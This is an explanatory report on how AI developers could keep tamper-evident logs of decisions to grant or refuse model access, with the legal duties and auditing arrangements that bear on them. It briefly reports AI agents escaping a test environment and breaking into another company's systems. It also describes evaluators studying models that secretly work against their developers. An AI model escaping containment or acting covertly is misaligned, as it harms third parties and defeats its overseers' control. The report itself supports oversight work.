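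Three hashes are enough because each step doubles the number of entries covered, from one to two, four and eight. Pellam doesn't need H1 or H2, because H12 already depends on both. To pass off a different text as entry 3, the developer would have to find two inputs with the same hash somewhere along the path. In general, a proof for one entry in a log of n entries needs at most log₂ n hashes, rounded up, which is 20 for a million entries. *Right to History* (2026), a proposal for logging the actions of AI agents, cites a finding by the computer scientists Crosby and Wallach that a proof for a log of 80 million events takes only 3 KB.

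The calculation must also distinguish entries from pairs of hashes. *RFC 9162* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling), which specifies public logs of website certificates, puts a byte of value 0 before each entry and a byte of value 1 before each pair of hashes. Without those bytes, someone could present H1 followed by H2 as the text of a single entry, because that entry's hash would also be H12.

### Comparing two versions of the log

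A consistency proof shows that a later log contains everything in an earlier one, unchanged and in the same order. At the end of March the developer's log had six entries, and its root was the hash of H1234 followed by H56. To show that the April log extends it, the developer supplies H1234, H56 and H78. Combining the first two reproduces the March root. Combining H56 with H78 gives H5678, and combining H1234 with H5678 gives the April root. If both roots match, the person checking knows that the first six entries are the same in both logs without having to read them.

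Suppose the manager had rewritten Wardlight's entry in April. This would change H2, and therefore H12 and H1234. The developer could still publish a valid root for the altered log, but neither the old H1234 nor the new one would reproduce both the March and April roots.

This only works if somebody outside the company has a copy of the March root. If the only copy is on the developer's website, the developer can swap out that copy when it changes the entry. The developer should therefore regularly send the current root to outsiders, and could print it in every decision letter. Rejected applicants would be useful recipients, since they have no reason to help the developer hide a change.

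The holders also need to compare their copies. Laurie and colleagues warn that a dishonest log operator can show different versions of the log to different people. A developer could keep one log for Pellam and another for Wardlight, and each would pass every consistency check. If Pellam and Wardlight compared roots for the same number of entries, the mismatch would expose the deception. Engineers call this exchange of roots "gossip", but the specification doesn't define how to do it. A developer could make the comparison simpler by printing the root where everyone sees the same copy, such as in a newspaper.

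The developer should also digitally sign each root so that it can't later deny issuing it. The choice of signature became more urgent in December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, without naming the algorithms. Based on the US government's advice, Valsorda (2026) inferred in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. Two common types of signature, Ed25519 and P-256, depend on these curves. If outsiders can forge signatures, they can invent a root the developer never issued, and the developer can dismiss a genuine root as a forgery.

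Valsorda's inference concerns signatures and the exchange of encryption keys, so it gives no reason to doubt the hashes in the tree. Valsorda recommends moving signatures to ML-DSA, a standard designed to resist quantum computers. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, says it remains confident in its quantum-resistant standards. Using ML-DSA from the start would be easier than switching later. Under the rules for certificate logs, an operator that needs to retire an algorithm must freeze the log and should begin a new one.

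### Website certificates as a precedent

Certificate Transparency, the public logging of website certificates, already uses Merkle trees on a very large scale. A certificate is a signed statement from a certification authority that a website controls its address, and browsers rely on it to tell the real site from an impostor. In 2011 attackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and used its keys to issue hundreds of false certificates. The industry introduced Certificate Transparency in response.

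An authority submits each new certificate to a log, whose operator returns a signed timestamp promising to add the certificate within a fixed period. Anyone with the timestamp can later demand an inclusion proof. If the operator can't provide one, the timestamp is evidence that it broke its promise. Many browsers reject a certificate unless it comes with proof that at least two logs have accepted it. Website owners can search the logs for certificates they never requested.

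Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) describes a case in which outsiders found unauthorized certificates through public logs, though slowly. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, runs a public service at the address 1.1.1.1 that helps millions of devices find websites. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian authority Fina issued twelve certificates for that address without Cloudflare's permission. Fina said they were for internal tests. Outsiders noticed them at the start of September 2025. Cloudflare staff mishandled two reports before a mailing list post reached the right team on 3 September. By the next morning, Fina had revoked the three certificates that were still active. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused any of the twelve.

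The evidence had been public for more than 18 months. Cloudflare runs certificate logs itself and alerts its customers to suspicious certificates, but its alerts didn't cover numerical addresses like 1.1.1.1. The alerts also produced too many irrelevant results, so Cloudflare hadn't turned them on for all its own domains. Cloudflare called the detection "a lucky one" because Fina could have left the certificates out of the logs. They would still have worked, since most software that uses this kind of service, unlike a browser, accepts unlogged certificates.

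A log of access decisions would also need readers who know what it should contain, and a penalty for omissions. A developer could copy the browsers' rule by having its servers refuse any account that lacks an inclusion proof for a current grant. It would then be hard for staff to forget to log a grant, but anyone who controls the servers could turn the check off.

### Committing to a confidential entry

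Anyone can read a certificate log, but a developer's records of its access decisions contain customers' secrets. The developer can instead publish a commitment, which is a hash that fixes the content of an entry without revealing it. If there is a dispute, the developer shows the entry to the people concerned, who hash it and check that the result matches the published hash.

A plain hash of a name is a poor commitment because outsiders can guess the name. If the developer publishes the SHA-256 hash of "Pellam Clinical", a competitor can hash the name of every hospital software supplier and look for a match. An ordinary laptop can hash five million company names in seconds. Hashing the date and outcome along with the name adds little protection, because 1,000 likely applicants, 365 possible dates and six possible outcomes make only 2.19 million combinations.

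The developer can prevent this guessing by adding a salt, a long random number, to each entry before hashing it. With a 256-bit salt, someone who guesses the rest of the entry correctly still has about 10⁷⁷ possible salts to try. Each entry needs its own salt, which must stay secret until the developer opens the commitment. Websites often store password salts beside the hashes, but doing that here would make guessing easy again. To open the commitment for Pellam, the developer hands over the entry and its salt. Pellam then calculates H3 and uses the inclusion proof as before.

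Each entry needs a salt even if the developer publishes only the root. Pellam's inclusion proof contains H4, the hash of another applicant's entry, so without a salt Pellam could test guesses about who that applicant was and whether its application succeeded. The developer can also salt and hash each of an entry's 17 fields separately and combine the hashes in a small tree. It could then show Pellam the criterion and the reasons without revealing the approver's name.

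Outsiders can still see how many entries there are and roughly when the developer added them. If the developer loses an entry's salt, nobody can check that entry again. An auditor should count an entry that the developer can't open as a failed check, because otherwise the developer could hide a decision by discarding the salt.

No AI developer is publicly known to use a log of this kind for access decisions. The closest known practice is Anthropic's public ledger of software flaws. Each entry is a hash of one finding's details, and Anthropic publishes only that hash and a date until it has notified the software's maintainer. The date comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day it calculated or listed the hash, so outsiders can be sure only that the finding existed by the time the hash became public. The tamper-proof log that Anthropic promised for staff access to conversations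 doesn't cover decisions about who gets a model.

Research proposals come closer to what access decisions would need. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) recommends recording AI-assisted assessments of funding applications in a log like those used for certificates. It also relies on a timestamp issued by a trusted authority before any dispute. In the hospital case, such a timestamp would show that the developer had written its reasons for refusing Pellam before Pellam complained.

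### False entries and unlogged grants

These methods reveal changes to what somebody logged, but not entries that were false from the start or grants that nobody logged. If the manager falsely wrote in March that Wardlight had supplied repair records, the log would preserve that entry. An engineer who opens an account for a friend without recording it leaves every root and proof valid.

To find a false entry, someone has to check its facts at the source, for example by asking Wardlight for the repair records or phoning the hospitals that gave references. Unlogged refusals are harder to find because there is no entry to check. The developer could give each applicant a signed receipt, similar to the timestamp for a certificate. An applicant missing from the log could then use the receipt to prove that the developer had left it out. Candidates for an invitation-only programme would have no receipt.

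An auditor can find unlogged grants by starting with live accounts and tracing each one back to a decision. Finding the account in the register isn't enough, because someone may have added it there without a decision. The auditor has to find the decision itself, check its inclusion proof and perhaps contact the customer. Doing this for every account takes a long time, so the auditor can check a random sample.

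Suppose a developer has 1,000 live accounts, of which 20 have no recorded decision, and the auditor picks 100 at random. The chance that the first account has a record is 980 in 1,000. If it does, 979 of the remaining 999 have one, and so on until the hundredth pick, when the chance is 881 in 901. The chance of missing all 20 unrecorded accounts is the product of these fractions:

980/1000 × 979/999 × … × 881/901 ≈ 0.119

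The auditor therefore has about an 88% chance of finding at least one of the 20. On average the sample will contain only two of them, so an auditor who finds even one should check all the accounts. Increasing the sample to 138 raises the chance to 95%.

The method is much weaker when there are few unrecorded accounts, as the same calculation shows for other numbers.

| Unrecorded accounts among 1,000 | Chance that a sample of 100 finds at least one | Chance that a sample of 300 finds at least one |
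|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30% |
| 5 | 41% | 83% |
| 20 | 88% | 99.9% |

Both samples would probably miss a single secret account for a favoured customer. The auditor should check every account that has access to the models that could do the most harm, since these models usually have fewer recipients.

The calculation also assumes that the auditor samples from a complete list. If the developer prepares the list from its own register, accounts missing from the register can't be in the sample. The auditor should instead take the list from the systems that log users in or bill them, and get a separate one from each cloud reseller. The developer shouldn't know the sampling date in advance, because staff could close an unrecorded account the day before and reopen it afterwards.

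## What the law requires developers to record

The developer in the hospital example kept its log by choice. None of the main AI laws in the European Union or the United States expressly requires a developer to record each decision to grant or refuse access to a model. These laws do require other documents that cover some of the same facts, and some let officials demand more.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act applies to companies that supply a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, whether or not they charge for it. It sets no minimum number of customers, so it would probably apply to a company that gave a single European bank access to a restricted model.

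In the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, *Article 53* requires the provider to document how it trained and tested the model and what the evaluations found. National authorities and the Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, can request this documentation. The provider must also give information to companies that want to build the model into their own products. The act's *Annex XII* lists what this information must include, such as the acceptable use policies, the release date and the "methods of distribution". A developer could meet that last requirement by writing that it offers the model through an API to approved organisations, without naming any of them.

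Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic risk", report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. The act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A developer may well restrict access to reduce the risk, and it then needs some evidence that the restriction works.

Article 91 lets the Commission request the provider's documentation or any additional information it needs to assess compliance, which could include a decision log. The request has to give its legal basis and purpose, specify the information and set a deadline. Only the Commission can make these requests, so an applicant who was refused access can't use Article 91 to request the log. A panel of independent scientists can ask the Commission to make a request.

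A legal power to demand records doesn't require developers to create them. A developer that never wrote down why it approved its customers can truthfully reply that it has no such records, but it would then struggle to show that it had vetted them.

*Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate the model if the documents are insufficient or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can request access through an API or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint outside experts. Officials could use this access to test whether the standard version of a model blocks the requests that the developer reserves for approved customers, but the test wouldn't show whether those customers deserved approval.

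The maximum fine under *Article 101* is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can fine a provider for negligent as well as intentional breaches, and for incorrect or incomplete answers as well as for refusing to answer. A developer that responded to a request with an outdated access register could be fined even if the mistake was unintentional. These enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

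### The Code of Practice

The act's duties for advanced models are broad, and a voluntary code of practice fills in the detail. Anthropic and OpenAI have both signed it. A company that doesn't sign has to show the European Commission another adequate way of complying. The Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* contains the parts of the code most relevant to access. Its chairs wrote that they drafted it assuming that only about 5 to 15 companies would be subject to it.

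The code comes closest to an express duty to record access in its rules on outside evaluators. Before putting a model on the market, a signatory must give the AI Office a Model Report. The report must explain why the signatory chose its outside evaluators, based on the code's qualification criteria. It must also describe the access and other resources they received, unless the evaluators send that information themselves. A signatory therefore has to record which evaluators got access, what they could do and why it chose them, but the code has no matching rule for customers.

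Another measure requires signatories to keep track of the "key decisions" they make in assessing and reducing systemic risk, and this may cover decisions about individual customers. The code gives limiting API access to vetted users as an example of a safety measure, so deciding to restrict a model this way is almost certainly a key decision. Whether each approval also counts is debatable. Arguably it does, because vetting reduces risk only if the company applies it case by case, and an approval that switches off an exploit filter changes what someone can do with the model. But the code calls for documentation in proportion to the risk, and approving the sixtieth hospital supplier under an unchanged rule hardly seems a key decision. A sensible reading would include exceptions to the rule and approvals that unlock the most dangerous capabilities, and leave out routine approvals.

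The retention period is also unclear. Signatories must keep a detailed description of their safety measures for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. The code then requires them to track key decisions but sets no period for keeping those records. It also lets a company keep this material in separate systems and compile it only when the AI Office asks. A developer could keep its vetting procedure for ten years and delete individual approvals much sooner without clearly breaking the code.

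The rules on outside influence are more definite. A signatory's safety framework must describe any process through which governments or other outsiders influence whether it releases a model. The Model Report must then state whether such input affected the decision. On a plain reading, this covers a request like the one that led OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 in June. It would not cover a ministry's phone call on behalf of one applicant, because the rules concern the release of the model. The company can redact the report it sends to the AI Office only where national security law requires it.

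After a serious incident, a signatory must report the chain of events and its causes, including the inputs to the model and any safeguards that failed. The first report on a serious cybersecurity breach is due within five days, and the company must keep the documentation for at least five years. If the breach began with a stolen login, the company could hardly explain it without its access register. According to the code's introduction, one reason to collect such information beforehand is that it may be lost or overwritten before a company learns of an incident. This is a real risk for activity logs kept for 30 days.

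Signatories must also protect the model's weights from outsiders and from their own staff until they publish or delete the weights, and must describe these protections in the Model Report. A company can't show that it controls employees' access to the weights without knowing which employees have access, so this measure effectively requires an internal access register. A model is exempt if it is less capable than one whose weights are already public.

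### California's SB 53

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) was the first US state law on frontier AI safety. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The law covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its stricter rules apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

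A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model. Deploying means making the model available to a third party for use, which includes a release to 50 chosen companies but not giving the model to someone mainly to evaluate it. The report must state any "generally applicable" restrictions on use. A developer would therefore have to publish the rules for a tier of access, but not the names of the companies in it or any special conditions for one of them.

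Large developers must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident. If a developer's framework promises that a named manager will approve every recipient of a restricted model and record the reasons, approving a recipient without recording the reasons would break the law. A developer that promises only "appropriate access controls" would not have that duty, which gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep the promises vague.

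A developer can redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but it must keep the redacted text for five years. This is the law's only general retention period. It would require a developer to keep any names it blacked out of a published list of partners, but it wouldn't apply to a list that was never in a published document.

The law doesn't give any official a specific power to demand a decision log. The state's Attorney General can sue, and could seek relevant records as part of the suit. Penalties of up to $1 million per violation apply to failing to publish, failing to report an incident, failing to follow the framework, and making misleading statements about safety. That list doesn't include failing to keep the redacted text.

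Incident reports are unlikely to reveal many access records. Unauthorised access to model weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury, so a theft that injures nobody may go unreported. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) point out in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that the law's reporting duty didn't apply even when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

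SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a developer. For example, a contract that bars a developer from disclosing its government users might override a duty to publish information about them.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed a heavily amended version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, in the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, closely follows California's law, with the same thresholds, the same transparency report that includes generally applicable restrictions, and the same five-year rule for redacted material. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

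The original version of New York's RAISE Act had a stronger rule on records. *New York’s RAISE Act Is Now Law*, by the law firm Falcon Rappaport & Berkman, describes a duty to keep the unredacted safety protocol and testing records for as long as the model was in use, plus five years. Even that rule wouldn't have required a log of who got access, because it covered safety protocols and tests.

Unlike California, New York has a new office, within its Department of Financial Services, that can consider additional reporting or publication requirements if it finds that they would help safety and transparency. The office could try to use this power to make developers regularly report how many access requests they approve and refuse, without a new law. A developer might object that access decisions have too little to do with catastrophic risk. The office would have a stronger case for models that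 help with cyberattacks or biological weapons than for ordinary early access.

Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with the office and renew it every two years. A privately held developer has to name everyone who owns at least 5% of it. New York will not learn from these statements who uses a developer's restricted models.

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* does not require large developers to have a published framework and an annual independent audit until 1 January 2028. The penalties match New York's.

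Because of its audit, Illinois is the state of the three where an outsider is most likely to see access records. The auditor must check whether the developer complied with the law's transparency section, including the duty to follow its own framework. The developer must provide all materials reasonably necessary for that check. If the framework limits a model to vetted organisations, the auditor could reasonably ask to see how staff vetted some of them. If the framework contains no relevant promise, the auditor has much weaker grounds for asking. The developer may require the auditor to read the files on its premises and take no copies.

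The developer must keep the full audit report "for as long as a frontier model is deployed plus 5 years". If the phrase refers to the audited model, the developer must keep a report on a model withdrawn in March 2031 until March 2036. But "a frontier model" could literally mean any frontier model, and then a company that always has one deployed could never discard a report. Under either reading, the rule doesn't cover the approval files behind the report, so a developer could delete them after the audit. The law's list of penalties also doesn't mention failure to keep records.

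Illinois also has a wider exemption than the other two states. Its definition of deployment excludes making a model available mainly for research, as well as for evaluation. A release only to university laboratories might therefore need no transparency report in Illinois, but it would need one in California unless the laboratories were mainly evaluating or developing the model.

### Export records and deemed exports

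US export rules impose the clearest duty to keep records about individual recipients, but only for exports. Under the Export Administration Regulations, a company must keep contracts, correspondence, notes and other documents related to an export for five years, usually counted from the export or the end of the transaction. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can demand them. The maximum civil penalty for a violation is the higher of $300,000, adjusted for inflation, and twice the value of the transaction. Deliberate violations can lead to criminal fines of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison.

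A developer that sends a model's unpublished weights to a company in Germany has to keep records of the export, even if no licence is needed. The same goes for a deemed export, which is a release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. The law treats the release as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. US permanent residents and people with refugee status or asylum don't count as foreign persons.

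Letting someone inspect material in a way that reveals the technology can count as a release. A Canadian engineer in San Francisco who can read a model's weights may therefore receive an export without downloading anything. The employer has to know the engineer's nationality before giving access, because whether it needs a licence depends on the technology and the country.

These rules fit hosted models poorly because users never see the weights. Under the department's older advice on cloud software, ordinary use of a hosted model wouldn't be an export, and the five-year rule wouldn't apply. A model's answer might contain controlled technology, such as how to build a restricted device, but that would depend on the answer, not on the grant of access.

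The June directive reflected the opposite view by requiring a licence for foreign use of Anthropic's models. The law firm HSF Kramer describes this as the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models. It links the directive to BIS's growing use of "is informed" letters, which impose licence requirements on a particular company for particular products and can arrive without public warning. Ending the licence requirement didn't settle whether using a hosted model is an export.

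If the June interpretation was right, the five-year rule would have covered the foreign employees who regained access to Mythos 5 late that month, and Anthropic would have to keep its records of their access until at least June 2031. It is less clear whether those records would include the employees' prompts. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic had only 90 minutes to comply with the letter it received, so a developer that might receive a similar one would be wise to decide in advance which records to preserve.

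### Bills in Congress

The FRONTIER Act and the Great American AI Act are only proposals, so they don't require developers to record their access decisions. Executive Order 14409 doesn't either. Goyal and colleagues note that some federal legislation would require audits of frontier AI companies, but an audit requirement alone wouldn't create a log of access decisions, as the Illinois law illustrates. A bill would cover those decisions directly only if it required developers to record each grant and refusal, or made their treatment of applicants part of the audit.

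Federal legislation could also weaken the state rules. SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law overrides it. All three states let developers meet some duties by following a federal rule that the state has recognised as equivalent, and in Illinois that rule must include independent audits. If Congress overrode the state laws entirely without adding its own rules on access, developers would no longer have even the indirect duties they have now.

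### Limits under privacy law

The passport scans, names and login times in access records are personal data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows an organisation to collect only the personal data its purpose requires, and to keep it only as long as that purpose lasts. The GDPR doesn't set a fixed period, so the organisation has to choose one, or at least a way of deciding one, tell the people concerned and be able to justify it. The maximum fine for breaking these principles is 4% of worldwide turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher, which is more than the maximum fine for withholding records from the AI Office.

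Under the GDPR, a legal duty to keep a record can justify keeping the personal data in it only if the duty comes from EU law or the national law of a member state. Duties under a US export order or an Illinois audit requirement don't qualify. To keep a French engineer's details for American officials, a developer would need another ground, most likely its own legitimate interests, which it would have to weigh against the engineer's interests. The engineer could ask the developer to delete the data, but the developer could keep whatever it needed for a legal claim, such as one over access.

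American privacy laws also limit how long companies can keep personal information. California bars them from keeping it longer than is reasonably necessary for the purpose they disclosed, and treats citizenship as sensitive information. According to HSF Kramer, Anthropic changed its privacy policy in June to say that it may collect citizenship and nationality data. In Illinois, companies must destroy biometric data once the original purpose for collecting it is complete or within three years of the person's last contact with them, whichever comes first. Biometric data can include the face scan that an identity service makes from a selfie.

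A developer can avoid much of the conflict by keeping the result of a check longer than the documents behind it. In the hospital case, it could delete the passport scan of Wardlight's signatory once the time for complaints had passed. It could keep a line for five years after the grant ended, showing that a named member of staff had checked a passport on 18 February and that the name matched. The five years is only an example, because no single law sets a period for the whole entry. The drawback of deleting the scan is that nobody could later re-examine it for signs of forgery.

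An append-only log makes deletion harder, because removing an engineer's name from the text of an entry changes the entry's hash and looks like tampering. The developer can instead keep personal details in a separate file and put only a salted hash of each in the log. When the retention period ends, the developer deletes the detail and its salt, and adds a dated log entry giving the reason. An auditor can then tell a scheduled deletion from a missing record, and can still check the rest of the decision.

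### Express and implied duties

The table compares the duties that the legal texts state with those that would cover access records only by implication.

| Regime and start date | Express duty | Access records covered only by implication | Who can demand records | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act; Commission enforcement from 2 August 2026 | Technical documentation, including methods of distribution | Records showing that restricted access reduces systemic risk | The Commission; national authorities for technical documentation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
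| EU Code of Practice; voluntary | Evaluators' access and the reasons for choosing them; government influence on release; safety measures, for ten years; serious incidents, for five | Customer grants that count as "key decisions", with no stated period; a register of staff with access to weights | AI Office | None of its own; the AI Act's fines apply to breaches of the act |
| California SB 53; 1 January 2026 | General restrictions on use; a safety framework; redacted text, for five years | Grants that the framework promises to record | No specific power; the Attorney General can sue | $1 million per violation |
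| New York RAISE Act; 1 January 2027 | As in California | As in California, plus anything the state adds by regulation | The new state office, if it makes such rules; the Attorney General can sue | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
| Illinois SB 315; 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 | As in California, plus the full audit report, for the period of deployment and five years more | Grants that an auditor needs to see to check the framework | The auditor; state officials can request the redacted report | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
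| US export rules; already in force | Records of exports and deemed exports, for five years | Access to a hosted model, if its use counts as an export | Bureau of Industry and Security | Civil: $300,000 before inflation or twice the transaction's value; criminal: $1 million and 20 years in prison |

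## Who should audit the records

Illinois will require audits of large frontier developers from 2028, but an auditor there may see access records only if the developer has committed in its safety framework to vetting recipients. Unless a law goes further, developers mostly decide whether anyone checks their decision logs and who does it.

Five kinds of auditor could do the work.

| Auditor | What it could see | Whom it answers to | What it may publish | How it might lose its independence |
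|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's internal audit team | Potentially everything, including applicants' files and staff emails | The developer's board | Normally nothing | Executives influence its budget and its members' careers |
| Private outside auditor | Whatever its contract allows | Its client and any professional body that licenses it | Usually a summary | The client pays and decides whether to renew |
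| Embedded evaluator | Internal systems within an agreed scope | Its own management and funders | Its own report, after the developer's redactions | The developer controls its access, and its staff may befriend the people they assess |
| Regulator or security agency | Whatever the law lets it demand, plus classified information | The government and the courts | Often little, because of trade secrets and classification | It may have influenced the decisions it audits |
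| Legislature's watchdog | Mainly government records | The legislature | Most of its reports, without classified parts | Lawmakers set its budget and request much of its work |

### Internal audit

An internal audit team checks a company's controls on behalf of its board. Such teams are standard at listed companies and banks. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes how an AI developer could set one up. The team's head, the chief audit executive, would report to the board, not to the managers whose work the team checks. The board would approve a plan of audits and receive the findings, and the team would later check whether managers had fixed the problems.

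Access decisions would need both a governance audit, which examines who may decide and whether they follow the rules, and a system audit, which examines controls such as logins and monitoring. Gomez and colleagues warn that a governance audit alone can mislead. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit agency Equifax kept written policies and risk registers but did not fix a flaw it knew about. A developer could likewise keep an excellent decision log while a cloud reseller leaves expired accounts open.

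The paper also suggests rules for handling sensitive material. Generalist auditors would read policies and personnel records through the company's ordinary systems. Technical auditors would examine model weights and security logs in a clean room, a computing environment with no outside network connection. The clean room would block copying, external drives and screen capture, and record everything the auditors did. The complete register belongs there too, but an auditor checking Pellam's refusal in the hospital example would need only one log entry and the evidence behind it.

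Auditors who can't see enough should say so and offer only "limited assurance". If they can read the rules but can't interview staff or see incident records, they can judge whether the rules are well designed but not whether anyone follows them.

Outsiders may still not trust a company to audit its own records. Gomez and colleagues prefer a mixed arrangement, in which an internal head keeps control of the most sensitive material and brings in outside specialists for important reviews. Anyone who helped design the vetting procedure would have to wait before auditing it. This arrangement makes the findings more credible, but they still go to a board that may want to keep a large customer happy, and a rejected applicant would probably never see them.

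### Outside auditors and levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for independent organisations to check developers' safety claims using confidential information. It lists decision logs among the material auditors should receive, along with meeting notes, incident reports and internal risk assessments. These logs are records of company decisions in general, which clearly include decisions about access, though the paper doesn't single those out. Some of its authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which evaluate AI models and could benefit from more demand for audits.

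The paper defines four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can support. They are separate from AL1 to AL3, which describe what an evaluator can do with a model. The last column below applies the assurance levels to access decisions, which the paper doesn't do.

| Level | Length and estimated cost | Main evidence | What it could show about access decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
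| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | The company's own statements, with some documents and interviews | A vetting procedure exists and staff can explain it |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Evidence the auditor gathers, including decision records and interviews across departments | The approvals and refusals in a sample followed the procedure |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Continuing access to any system, process or decision | Grants and withdrawals keep to the rules as staff make them |
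| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, several independent teams, unannounced inspections | Hidden accounts are very unlikely, even if managers are trying to deceive the auditors |

The authors describe their cost estimates as very uncertain. The estimates also cover much more than access, so an audit of the decision log alone should cost less. In January 2026 the authors thought AAL-1 was already achievable and AAL-2 would be achievable by the middle of the year. They thought the two higher levels might be achievable in 2027 if significant investment began soon. AAL-2 is the lowest useful level for access decisions, because an AAL-1 auditor relies largely on the company's own account of what happened.

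Brundage and colleagues also warn against auditing only a developer's best-known product. Companies keep preview versions for partners and versions trained for particular customers. An auditor could correctly conclude that the public model is well controlled but miss a riskier version that 50 partners are using. A good register of who has access to which version would help.

According to the paper, if a developer withholds evidence without an adequate reason, the auditor should count that against the developer, as financial auditors do. In the hospital example, an auditor who couldn't get Wardlight's file would treat the approval as unjustified.

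The usual arrangement, in which the client pays the auditor, is harder to fix. Even if the fee doesn't depend on the result, the auditor may worry about losing next year's contract. Independence rules in other fields often set a threshold for the share of a firm's annual fees that comes from one client, at 10% or 15%. There are so few frontier developers that a specialist auditor could easily exceed this. Brundage and colleagues recommend publishing financial ties, imposing waiting periods on people who move between auditors and developers, and finding other ways to pay auditors. At AAL-3, someone other than the developer would have to provide the money. They also want a body to inspect the auditors, like the US board that has overseen the auditors of public companies since the Enron accounting scandal.

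Anthropic has acknowledged the problem. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic would pay the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside the AI company, but said that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture is also one of the 28 partner firms in OpenAI's Daybreak programme, so if it ever audited OpenAI's access decisions, it would be checking a list that includes itself.

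### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, that it had started giving a six-person METR team "employee-like access". The team can use internal tools almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment staff, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reported that Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but the company can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

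Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and publish a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. But readers can't check much of the reasoning behind those conclusions.

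Redactions would probably do less damage to an audit of access decisions. A finding that four of 60 decisions broke the rules is useful without customers' names, and it wouldn't help a competitor build a better model.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four organisations. 金融界's *OpenAI要把家底给外人看？* (2026) describes their assignments. METR will look for unusual behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. Apollo Research will study whether models secretly work against their developers' intentions. Goodfire will analyse the computations inside models during training, and Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, will assess OpenAI's own safety tests.

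Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes tighter terms than Anthropic's for a six-week pilot that starts in December. OpenAI must approve each member of the team and decides whether to grant any further access they request. It will see the report before publication and can request the redaction of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can't publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally. But it can say which requests for access OpenAI turned down and whether redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions. It can also take disputes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will get the full report.

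Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month pilot with six staff, in which Apollo had a similar right to explain the limits of its work. OpenAI can also ask the assessors to delay publication.

Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised evaluators employee-level access in September, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) called the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed that the pilot fell short of the promise but welcomed the choice of assessors. Neither company gave up control over publication easily. In October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish,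 to protect their trade secrets.

None of the four OpenAI assignments includes access decisions. METR's role at Anthropic is broader and might include them. In a pledge quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said embedded evaluators should "verify adherence to safety practices and commitments". Giving Mythos 5.2 only to vetted organisations is arguably such a commitment. But Anthropic's announcement refers to risk assessments, and no public document gives METR the task of examining who got a model or why. As of early December 2026, no outside auditor is publicly known to be checking either company's access decisions.

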